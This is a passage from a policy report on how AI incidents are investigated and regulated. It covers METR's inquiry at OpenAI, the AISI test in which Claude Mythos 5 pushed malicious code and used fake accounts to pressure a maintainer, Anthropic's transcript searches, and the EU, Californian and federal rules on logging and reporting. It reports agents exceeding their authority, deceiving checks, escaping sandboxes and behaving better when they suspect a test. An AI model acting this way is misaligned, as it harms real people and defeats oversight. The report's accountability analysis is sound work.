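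Two senators have asked for more information. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published questions to OpenAI, including whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, and asked for answers by 24 September. Senator Josh Hawley planned a Senate subcommittee investigation and sent 16 questions due on 1 October, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident.

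### What METR had asked for

METR had published a proposal for such investigations in late July, just before its work at OpenAI began. It wanted AI companies to systematically log serious misbehaviour by agents and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. It expected plenty of cases because in May it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

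The Decoder's account of the proposal makes it possible to compare what METR wanted with what it got a few days later.

| METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only; no access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
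| Searches of training data for earlier cases | Outside the agreement |
| For the deepest inquiries, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Outside the agreement |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had fairly good evidence of what had happened but poor evidence of why. Searching the training data would probably be the best next step, because OpenAI has already done it and an outsider could repeat the search. Retraining a large model without some of its data would test the cause more convincingly but could be extremely expensive. Retraining smaller models would cost less, though they might not behave the same way.

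METR's proposal also allowed for quick, narrow investigations that would give the public basic facts before a full inquiry. The work at OpenAI fits that description, and its title calls it brief.

### The October dismissals

Outside investigators depend on employees who will explain how a system works and say where to look. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

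The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. An employee with permission to talk to an outside evaluator can still share something the company had good reason to protect, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule selectively against people whose views it dislikes. To decide between these explanations, someone would need to know what the three disclosed, what the policies said and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

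Whatever the answer, other employees now have reason to be careful. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA knows in advance which reports the FAA may not use, but an AI researcher talking to METR has to rely on their employer's view of what was appropriate, which the employer may form only afterwards. A written agreement that lists what staff may discuss with investigators and bars retaliation for discussing it would protect both the researchers and a company with real secrets.

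### Replaying the British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident that July. Unlike METR at OpenAI, it could still run the model involved.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and had deliberately given them internet access. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its model Claude Mythos 5, which did the challenge 43 times. That leaves one case in the other models' 79 runs.

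In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute says this caused no real-world harm.

In such situations, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. If that belief caused the attack, the attack resulted from a factual mistake, and clearer information about who was real should prevent a repeat. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rebuilding the situation in a closed simulation, observing the model and asking it about the limits of its task.

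Tests gave little support to the explanation that the model attacked because it believed the people affected were simulated. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues judged that its reasons for thinking the people were simulated were invalid, and found similar but weaker results in models from other companies. An investigator who had read only the original transcript might have recorded the belief as the cause and recommended a clearer warning, which would probably not have worked.

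The experiment has a weakness that is hard to avoid. The people in the replays were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, and telling it otherwise may not have convinced it. The model's answers about harm to real people weaken this objection but do not remove it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice is sound because the same reasoning appeared in July, when the people were real.

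AISI was investigating an incident in its own test, which gave it some reason to stress the model's faults over its own decision to allow internet access. Anthropic had the opposite interest, but in a separate analysis published the same day, it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Because their interests were opposed, their agreement is better evidence than either report alone.

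Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models might behave worse when they detect no sign of a test.

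### Anthropic's missed incident and its agreement with METR

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity tests. It found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts.

In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the earlier search had overlooked. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software first checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

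The search recovered every known case, so it probably didn't miss many others. This is good evidence that the four were the only serious cases of their kind in the records Anthropic searched. But a Claude model read the flagged transcripts of other Claude models, which carries the same risk of shared bias that METR faced at OpenAI.

All four incidents involving Claude happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. OpenAI's agents found their own way out, whereas AISI had deliberately switched internet access on. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. He thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

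By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an outside inquiry into its incidents. Anthropic had already found the fourth case while preparing for the inquiry, because it needed to hand over a complete set of records and discovered that its own set was incomplete. This is evidence against the argument, which companies sometimes make, that outside review adds little to what their own staff can find.

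METR has since published two assessments of Anthropic on other subjects, under very different terms. For the short *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers saw only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much more access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

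## The EU AI Act and American state laws: duties to log and report

OpenAI decided what METR could see in August 2026, and another company could have refused an outside investigation. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that take some of these choices away from companies. The EU's AI Act requires logs and incident reports for AI in sensitive settings such as hospitals, but most of those duties will not apply until December 2027 or later. The state laws cover only developers of the most powerful models, and neither requires logs of what an AI system did.

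### High-risk systems and the postponed dates

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. One annex lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and triaging emergency patients. Another lists products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. AI used as a safety component in one of these products can also be high-risk.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators explain in the recitals that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. According to the law firm Reed Smith, machinery left the high-risk regime and will get similar requirements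 under its own law, while medical devices stayed in.

The start date for incident reports is less clear. The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains the logging rules and the test for high-risk systems. The articles on monitoring and reporting are in a different chapter, and the Act's general start date stayed at 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). But a duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems can hardly work before the rules that define those systems apply, so in practice it probably also starts in December 2027.

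Systems already on the market by then, and later copies of them, are exempt until their design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline to comply, 2 August 2030. A vendor may replace the language model underlying an AI agent several times a year. If that does not count as a significant change, a triage agent launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years.

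### What companies must record and keep

The Act defines the provider as the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. This is often the developer, but in the cancer patient's call it would be the hospital's vendor.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the logs must help people spot situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor the system after sale, and supervise its daily operation.

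Only systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, have a list of required contents:

- when each use started and ended;
- the database against which the system checked its input;
- the input that produced a match;
- the people who verified the result.

There is no such list for a triage agent. Article 12 does not mention the text the model received, the replies from its tools or its written reasoning. A vendor could record only the time of each call and the queue chosen, and claim that this was enough. The claim would be weak, since such a log would rarely reveal a risk, but the article does not settle whether the log is sufficient.

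Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator who arrives eight months after an incident may therefore find full documentation of the agent's design but no logs of what it did during the incident.

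The words "under their control" leave a gap when the evidence is on a supplier's servers. Article 25 partly fills it by requiring the provider to have a written agreement with each supplier, including the model's developer, on the information and technical access the provider needs in order to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The two companies still negotiate the terms themselves, and a small vendor has little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

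### Standards for logs

The detail missing from Article 12 is supposed to come from technical standards. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. Two draft standards deal with logs. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging by AI systems in general. Both were still drafts in 2025, and in July 2026 EU legislators were still citing the "delayed availability of standards".

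The standards will have to suit systems as different as a credit-scoring formula and an agent that uses a dozen tools. This will tempt their writers to leave most fields optional, as the draft standard for the ethical black box did. For agents, it would be better to make a few fields compulsory, especially the full text passed to the model and each tool's output, which mattered most in the hinge order.

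Some regulated products may have fewer logging duties in future. By August 2027 the European Commission must decide where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and may then limit parts of the Act for those products, including Articles 12 and 19, which cover recording events and keeping the provider's logs.

### After a failure

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, including data from deployers. The Act originally required the Commission to issue a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027.

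A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, then the distributor and the authorities. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73 the provider must report it as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadlines run from the day the provider or deployer learns of the incident:

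- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement, which roughly means a breach that harms people in several member states;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for anything else.

The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. This is sensible, because the provider may need more than the two weeks allowed for reporting to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the instructions or the hospital's own software.

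The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. EU rules on medical devices contain almost the same wording, which suits a pump that somebody might take apart better than it suits software. It is unclear whether an urgent repair to the agent's instructions counts as an investigation. More importantly, once the provider has told the authorities, Article 73 does not require it to keep a working copy of the old version. OpenAI went further than this rule would require when it encrypted and kept its research model after the Hugging Face break-in.

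A national market surveillance authority receives the report. It has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission. It can demand logs, documentation and training data from the provider, and source code if those prove insufficient. If it cannot complete its investigation because it cannot get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest models. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.

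When one company built both the model and the system, the AI Office usually handles the case itself. In these cases, the Omnibus lets it enter and seal business premises, question staff, and order the company to explain its system and keep any data needed to check compliance.

All these powers serve to establish whether a company broke the Act. An investigator looking for the cause of a failure needs much of the same evidence, but a system can fail even if it fully complies. The Act does not create an equivalent of the NTSB, which investigates accidents whether or not anyone broke a rule and publishes its findings.

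Companies also lack final guidance on what to report. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, nearly two months after the final version was due. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the final version was still unpublished in mid-2026.

### General-purpose models

Developers of the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since August 2025. The main one, in Article 55, is to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible remedies, as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. Reports go to the AI Office. The Commission could not fine companies for breaking these rules until August 2026.

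A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. It repeats the Act's deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The developer keeps its records for at least five years. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template that, according to Digital Policy Alert, follows the Code's list of required information.

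These terms are better for an investigator than Article 73's because they call for a root cause and preserve the records for ten times as long. But they only take effect once the developer hears about the harm. A model company that sees only anonymous text from a telephone service may never learn that a patient was admitted to intensive care.

The Commission has also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protects companies less than NASA's reporting system protects pilots, because it does not stop an authority from using a report against the company that filed it.

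### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety frameworks and send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state.

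Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of event that qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
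- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) summarises the kinds of contribution that count, which include giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Only the clause on deception covers events in which nobody has yet come to harm.

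The reports can be short. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they cover the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. The state can share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The public cannot obtain it through a records request, and CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators may receive a version that omits anything the company calls a trade secret. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a summary of the incidents reported to it.

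SB 53 forbids companies from punishing employees who report serious dangers. But critics in Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, object that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The main protection now covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

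New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version adopts California's definition of a safety incident, replacing an earlier one based on harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

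New York's choice supports an argument in Ziosi (2026), *Trust but Verify*, that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. A gap in California's definition of an incident now carries over to New York's.

### SB 53 and the events of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first big test of that definition, and the law did not cover it, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because the agents expected a check on their work and tried to fool it. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were taking a test at the time, or that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and a stricter bill that the governor vetoed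 in 2024, called SB 53's narrower scope a mistake.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A company that has already had an incident loses little by supporting a broader duty to report, which would also apply to its competitors. Even so, the request is good evidence that the company most affected does not consider wider reporting unworkable.

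Because reports are confidential, outsiders cannot reliably check whether any company filed one in 2026. The published summaries may give a first indication in 2027. The law's publication requirement has been easier to monitor because outsiders can see when a required document is missing. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the releases may have broken SB 53. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the group could not sue under it.

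### The missed emergency under both sets of laws

Suppose the chemotherapy patient with a fever calls a hospital in Lyon in 2029. The agent again files the call as a request to move an appointment, and the patient again ends up in intensive care.

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply if the vendor intended the agent for emergency triage. The vendor may say that it sold a scheduling assistant. If the hospital used it to decide which callers reached a nurse, the hospital may have changed the assistant's intended purpose and taken on the provider's duties. The vendor would normally have to supply documentation and technical access. But it owes no such help if it clearly specified, for example in the contract, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and the hospital could then have to meet the provider's duties with little of the evidence.

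If the vendor did sell the agent for triage, it has 15 days to report the incident, or 10 if the patient dies. If the agent is also a medical device, the injury is reported through the separate system for devices, and the AI Act requires a report only if the incident breached fundamental rights. A French authority could then seek the records below.

| Record | What the AI Act secures | What may still be missing |
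|---|---|---|
| Time of the call and the queue chosen | Logs from the vendor or hospital, for at least six months | Any detail that the vendor chose not to log |
| The agent's instructions that night | Technical documentation, for ten years | The exact wording, if the documentation describes only the design |
| The reason for Tuesday's change | The vendor's procedures for managing changes | The hospital's request for fewer calls to nurses |
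| The text the model received | Nothing specific | All of it, if nobody logged it |
| The model version | Information from its developer, through the AI Office if necessary | A working copy for replay |
| The scheduling software's own log | Nothing, unless it forms part of the AI system | The command as the software received it |

The authority could probably establish that the agent chose the wrong queue and that its instructions had changed, but might not be able to tell whether the word "fever" ever reached the model. The Act would not have required a report if the call had been only a near miss.

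SB 53 would secure none of these records at a hospital in Sacramento. The vendor probably does not train frontier models. Even if it did, placing a call in the wrong queue is not a loss of control in any ordinary sense, and one injured patient falls far short of a catastrophe. New York's law would not secure the records either. The patient could sue, and a court could order the companies to produce whatever records they still had.

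### Privacy and the OpenAI preservation order

European privacy law limits how long companies may keep the logs that the AI Act requires. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose, and people can often demand deletion. The AI Act does not override these rules. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the Omnibus restated that privacy law continues to apply.

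In most cases the two laws do not conflict. If the patient in Lyon asked for deletion after two months, the hospital could refuse, because the GDPR makes an exception for data that a company has a legal duty to keep. After six months the hospital would need another reason, such as a pending lawsuit. Harms that nobody has noticed by then are harder to deal with. If the agent were slightly worse at understanding callers with a strong accent, the pattern might take a year to emerge, and by then the hospital might have deleted the calls that would prove it.

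On 13 May 2025, by contrast, an American magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and they feared that users who had made ChatGPT reproduce their articles would delete the evidence. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises. Its duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September, but it had to keep what it had already saved.

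The publishers could not know in advance which conversations would matter. But to preserve evidence that some users had read newspaper articles for free, the order also preserved the medical worries and private confessions of a vast number of people. It exempted customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. A hospital would then have good reason to ask for such a contract, and if it got one, an investigator would later find none of its data at the model's developer. Orders this broad can reduce the evidence available in future cases.

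The AI Office's power to order retention is a better model, because it covers only what the office considers necessary to check a particular company's compliance. A similar rule for deployers would help. It could require a hospital that learns of a serious incident or near miss to set aside the related logs immediately and keep them until the investigation ends, while its other logs expire on schedule. Neither the AI Act nor the state laws contain an automatic duty of this kind.

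### Cost and too many reports

Companies complained that the AI Act was expensive to follow, and EU legislators partly agreed. The Omnibus describes the burden as "heavier than expected". Storing text logs adds little to the cost. Staff, documentation and legal advice cost far more, and companies had to pay for them without knowing what the standards would require.

That was a good argument for delay, but it means that for another 16 months a vendor can sell a triage agent in Europe without any duty under the Act to make it keep logs. The EU could have reduced the loss of evidence by starting earlier with a simple rule to keep whatever logs a system already produces.

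The objection about over-reporting is that cautious companies will report everything. The Act covers harm that a system causes "indirectly", requires a report when a causal link is only reasonably likely, and carries large fines. Hospitals see serious harm every day, and as they use AI more, it will play some part in many of those cases. Authorities that have to act within seven days could spend their time on reports from which they learn nothing.

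The Act already removes some duplicate reports. Banks and medical device makers report most incidents under their own sectors' rules. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the draft guidance would require a bank to send an additional report only if an incident affected fundamental rights, for example through discriminatory loan decisions.

The number of remaining reports matters less than whether anyone has time to read them. NASA handles a huge volume of reports from aviation staff because it has analysts to sort them and follow them up. An authority with a handful of staff would struggle with a few thousand. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload, but a threshold set too high excludes serious incidents. The most serious known incident involving AI agents did not qualify for reporting under SB 53. Companies could instead submit a short notice for lesser events and near misses,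 and a full report only when an analyst asks for one. This would take companies little effort and give authorities a chance to see a pattern before someone is hurt.

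## American proposals for a national system of AI assurance

No general federal law in the United States requires AI companies to keep logs or report incidents. Since 2024, researchers, members of Congress and the head of one leading AI company have proposed ways to fill the gap. Nearly all want someone to collect or check evidence of AI failures, but they disagree about how much choice companies should have.

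### MITRE's memo for the next president

In July 2024, a few months before the presidential election, MITRE's *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation* (2024) set out the first full plan. It made nine recommendations to the incoming administration, with a timetable for the first year. Four of them would form a national system:

- an executive order, within six months, that makes AI systems auditable and leads to standards for audit trails;
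- an assurance plan for each consequential use of AI, fitted to its sector, which sets out how people will manage the risks for as long as the system runs;
- an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), where firms share real incidents anonymously and analysts look for root causes;
- a National AI Center of Excellence to coordinate the rest and carry lessons from one sector's regulator to another's.

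An assurance plan for the cancer patients' telephone line would presumably have listed a missed emergency among its risks. The hospital would have had to update the plan as new risks were discovered, which might have prompted it to re-examine Tuesday's change.

The memo does not specify what an audit trail must contain, how long anyone must keep it or who may read it. Its stated reasons for wanting audit trails are to track misuse, hold individuals accountable and maintain public trust, which do not quite cover finding out why a system failed when nobody misused it. No body in the plan can demand a company's records, so the analysts at the sharing centre would see only what firms sent them. The memo proposes more federal funding but does not name a sum. MITRE also suggests a network of assurance laboratories modelled on its own. It already runs research centres for the government, so it could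 expect some of the work.

### Federal action since the memo

The White House took up part of this in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan directed the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC, although a year earlier MITRE had described one as recently established. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to work with industry so that incident-response teams have standards and tools for AI. Finally, it called for changes to CISA's playbooks for cyber incidents so that an agency's head of security would consult its head of AI.

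These measures treat an AI incident mainly as a security problem. MITRE's idea was broader, because it pointed out in its memo that AI systems also fail without an attacker, through bias, misinterpretation and gradual loss of accuracy. A centre for sharing security threats would have little use for reports of such failures, such as a patient with a fever being placed in the wrong queue.

The government does not seem to have adopted MITRE's central idea, a compulsory standard for AI audit trails. The current administration prefers agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026 it published an executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott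 and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published five commitments from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments mentions logs or incident reports.

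### The 2026 logging memorandum

The government has been stricter about its own computers. On 22 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets many rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-26-14. It replaced a 2021 memo that required agencies to keep vast quantities of logs with no clear use. The new memo "minimizes red tape" and contains costs, according to wording quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

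The memorandum *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) requires agencies to log enough to establish which account performed each operation, what it opened, changed or destroyed, and who gained new privileges. Timestamps must come from synchronised clocks. If someone may have broken into a federal network, the agency must give its logs to CISA and the FBI on request. The rules cover systems that contractors run for an agency, but not military, intelligence or other national security systems.

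The memorandum contradicts itself on how long agencies must keep logs. One appendix sets a minimum of six months in searchable form and a year in an archive. The next appendix grades agencies by level and requires six months of searchable logs only at the top level. Agencies have to reach only the level below, which requires three months. An agency short of money will probably follow the weaker requirement.

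The memorandum treats AI as a tool for attackers and a possible aid to monitoring, but it sets no rule for logging what an AI agent does. Suppose a Veterans Affairs hospital had run the cancer patient's telephone line. Its logs would show the agent's account opening the patient's file and writing to the appointments system. They would not have to include the text the model received, so nobody could tell from them whether that text included the word "fever". CISA and the FBI could not use the memorandum to request the logs, because there had been no break-in.

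CISA has to write a detailed guide to federal logging and review it at least once a year, partly to keep up with new technology. The agency could easily improve the guide by adding a few fields for AI agents, starting with the full text passed to the model. Vendors that changed their products to sell to the government might then offer the same logs to their other customers.

### The Council on Foreign Relations plan

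*Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen's 2026 plan for the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research organisation, relies much more on the market. Nguyen observes that no federal system tracks AI failures across industries. The plan divides the work of building one among several parties.

| Who | What they would do | What would give it force |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies that buy AI | Demand tamper-evident logs, limits on what agents can do, and points where a person must decide | Contracts and insurance prices |
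| NIST | Set common measures, test procedures and criteria for certification | Use by buyers, auditors and insurers |
| Accounting and audit firms | Examine AI systems as thoroughly as they examine accounts | The trust of boards and regulators |
| Congress | Pay $50 million to $100 million a year for independent evaluation in defence, health and critical services | Federal budgets |
| An independent board in the Commerce Department | Run a voluntary repository of AI incidents | Legal protection for those who report |

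The public money is meant to fix a conflict of interest, because most evaluators now depend on a few philanthropists or on the laboratories whose models they test. The sum is modest, since even $100 million is less than two-thirds of the Consolidated Audit Trail's original budget for 2026. METR valued its free use of OpenAI's models at about $400,000 for one investigation with six days on site. At that rate, $50 million would cover the computing for about 125 such investigations and leave nothing for salaries. Nguyen also intends the money to pay for testing systems, and does not give a figure for the repository.

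The repository would copy NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its board would be separate from the Federal Trade Commission and industry-specific regulators, and Congress would have to guarantee that a report could not lead to enforcement. That guarantee is harder to arrange for companies than for pilots. A pilot who reports an honest mistake to NASA has the penalty waived, but an AI company with the same protection could escape a penalty by reporting a fault it had known about for a year. A sensible law would protect the report and leave the underlying logs open to regulators and courts, much as families can sue after a plane crash using the facts the NTSB gathered but not its conclusions.

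A larger gap in Nguyen's plan is the lack of an investigator. Nguyen complains that the NTSB convenes within hours of a Boeing 737 MAX crash, while no authority can establish what happened when an AI system fails catastrophically. But his plan would create only a counterpart to NASA's reporting system, not to the NTSB.

### Whether assurance pays

Nguyen's main argument is commercial. He expects the country that first builds a trusted system of assurance to set the world's standards, and its companies to charge more for validated products. He thinks Chinese systems would win customers who care most about price but could not enter hospitals, banks or sensitive government work. Some critics fear the burden of compliance. Nguyen replies that companies pay for compliance once or at intervals, while distrust keeps growing. He adds that American airlines opposed reporting rules and later gained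 a competitive advantage from their safety records.

Nguyen's most recent example is the open-source assistant OpenClaw. It spread quickly in January 2026, and within days researchers had found more than 230 malicious packages in its official registry of add-ons. Some companies have since banned it. This is decent evidence that products with poor security lose business customers, but it does not show that good assurance lets companies charge more, and Nguyen gives no prices to show that.

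Microsoft's experience suggests that buyers can't be relied on to demand good logs. Few if any victims of the 2023 email intrusion, apart from the State Department, had paid for the log that exposed it. If the Commerce Department did not pay for a good log, a hospital choosing an AI telephone agent probably won't insist on one either, at least until it has had an accident. Going first has not obviously helped the EU, which passed the AI Act in 2024 and postponed its main rules two years later, partly because of the cost.

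*AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation* (Murdick and Vogel, 2025) makes a narrower and more convincing version of the commercial argument, which is that companies that systematically track AI failures build better products and avoid mistakes others have already made. However, a firm gets much of that benefit from its own logs even if no one else sees them, and sharing its reports also helps its competitors. The business case for keeping records is therefore good, but the case for sharing them is much weaker.

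### Public money for assurance research

The argument for Congress to fund AI assurance is that some of the research is a public good, meaning that everyone can use the results, including people who paid nothing towards them. Firms tend to spend too little on such research.

*Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), applies this argument to AI. ARI attributes the problem to competition, which pushes AI companies to spend on more advanced models, and to the exceptional difficulty of the research. Current techniques for looking inside a model explain only parts of its behaviour, and no defence reliably withstands attacks designed to defeat it. ARI compares the task to the Human Genome Project, which the government paid for and many companies later built on. It also cites federal medical research, which it says increased the number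 of patents without driving out private investment.

Companies take on plenty of hard research when they expect to profit from it, so the second force is not a market failure by itself. They can profit from a more reliable model, so they will do part of this work without public money. The case for public money is strongest for tools that help outsiders establish what went wrong, because a developer has little reason to build a tool whose main use is to show that the developer was at fault. Such tools include ways to replay an agent's run or trace a behaviour back to its training.

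ARI wants Congress to set up research programmes and appropriate the money for them, with the Reliable AI Research Act as a first step. Both are necessary because Congress can create a programme by law and then not fund it. ARI also points to AI Forge, a new programme at DARPA, the military's research agency, as a sign that the administration understands the need. The AI Action Plan had asked DARPA for work on understanding and controlling AI models. As a military agency, however, DARPA will naturally start with military problems, so work on civilian uses such as hospital telephone lines may come later.

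Federal funding would not solve the problem of access. METR's investigators at OpenAI had plenty of computing power but could not run the main model or search its training records.

### Voluntary and compulsory reporting in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills on AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Three from 2026 differ in how they treat incidents.

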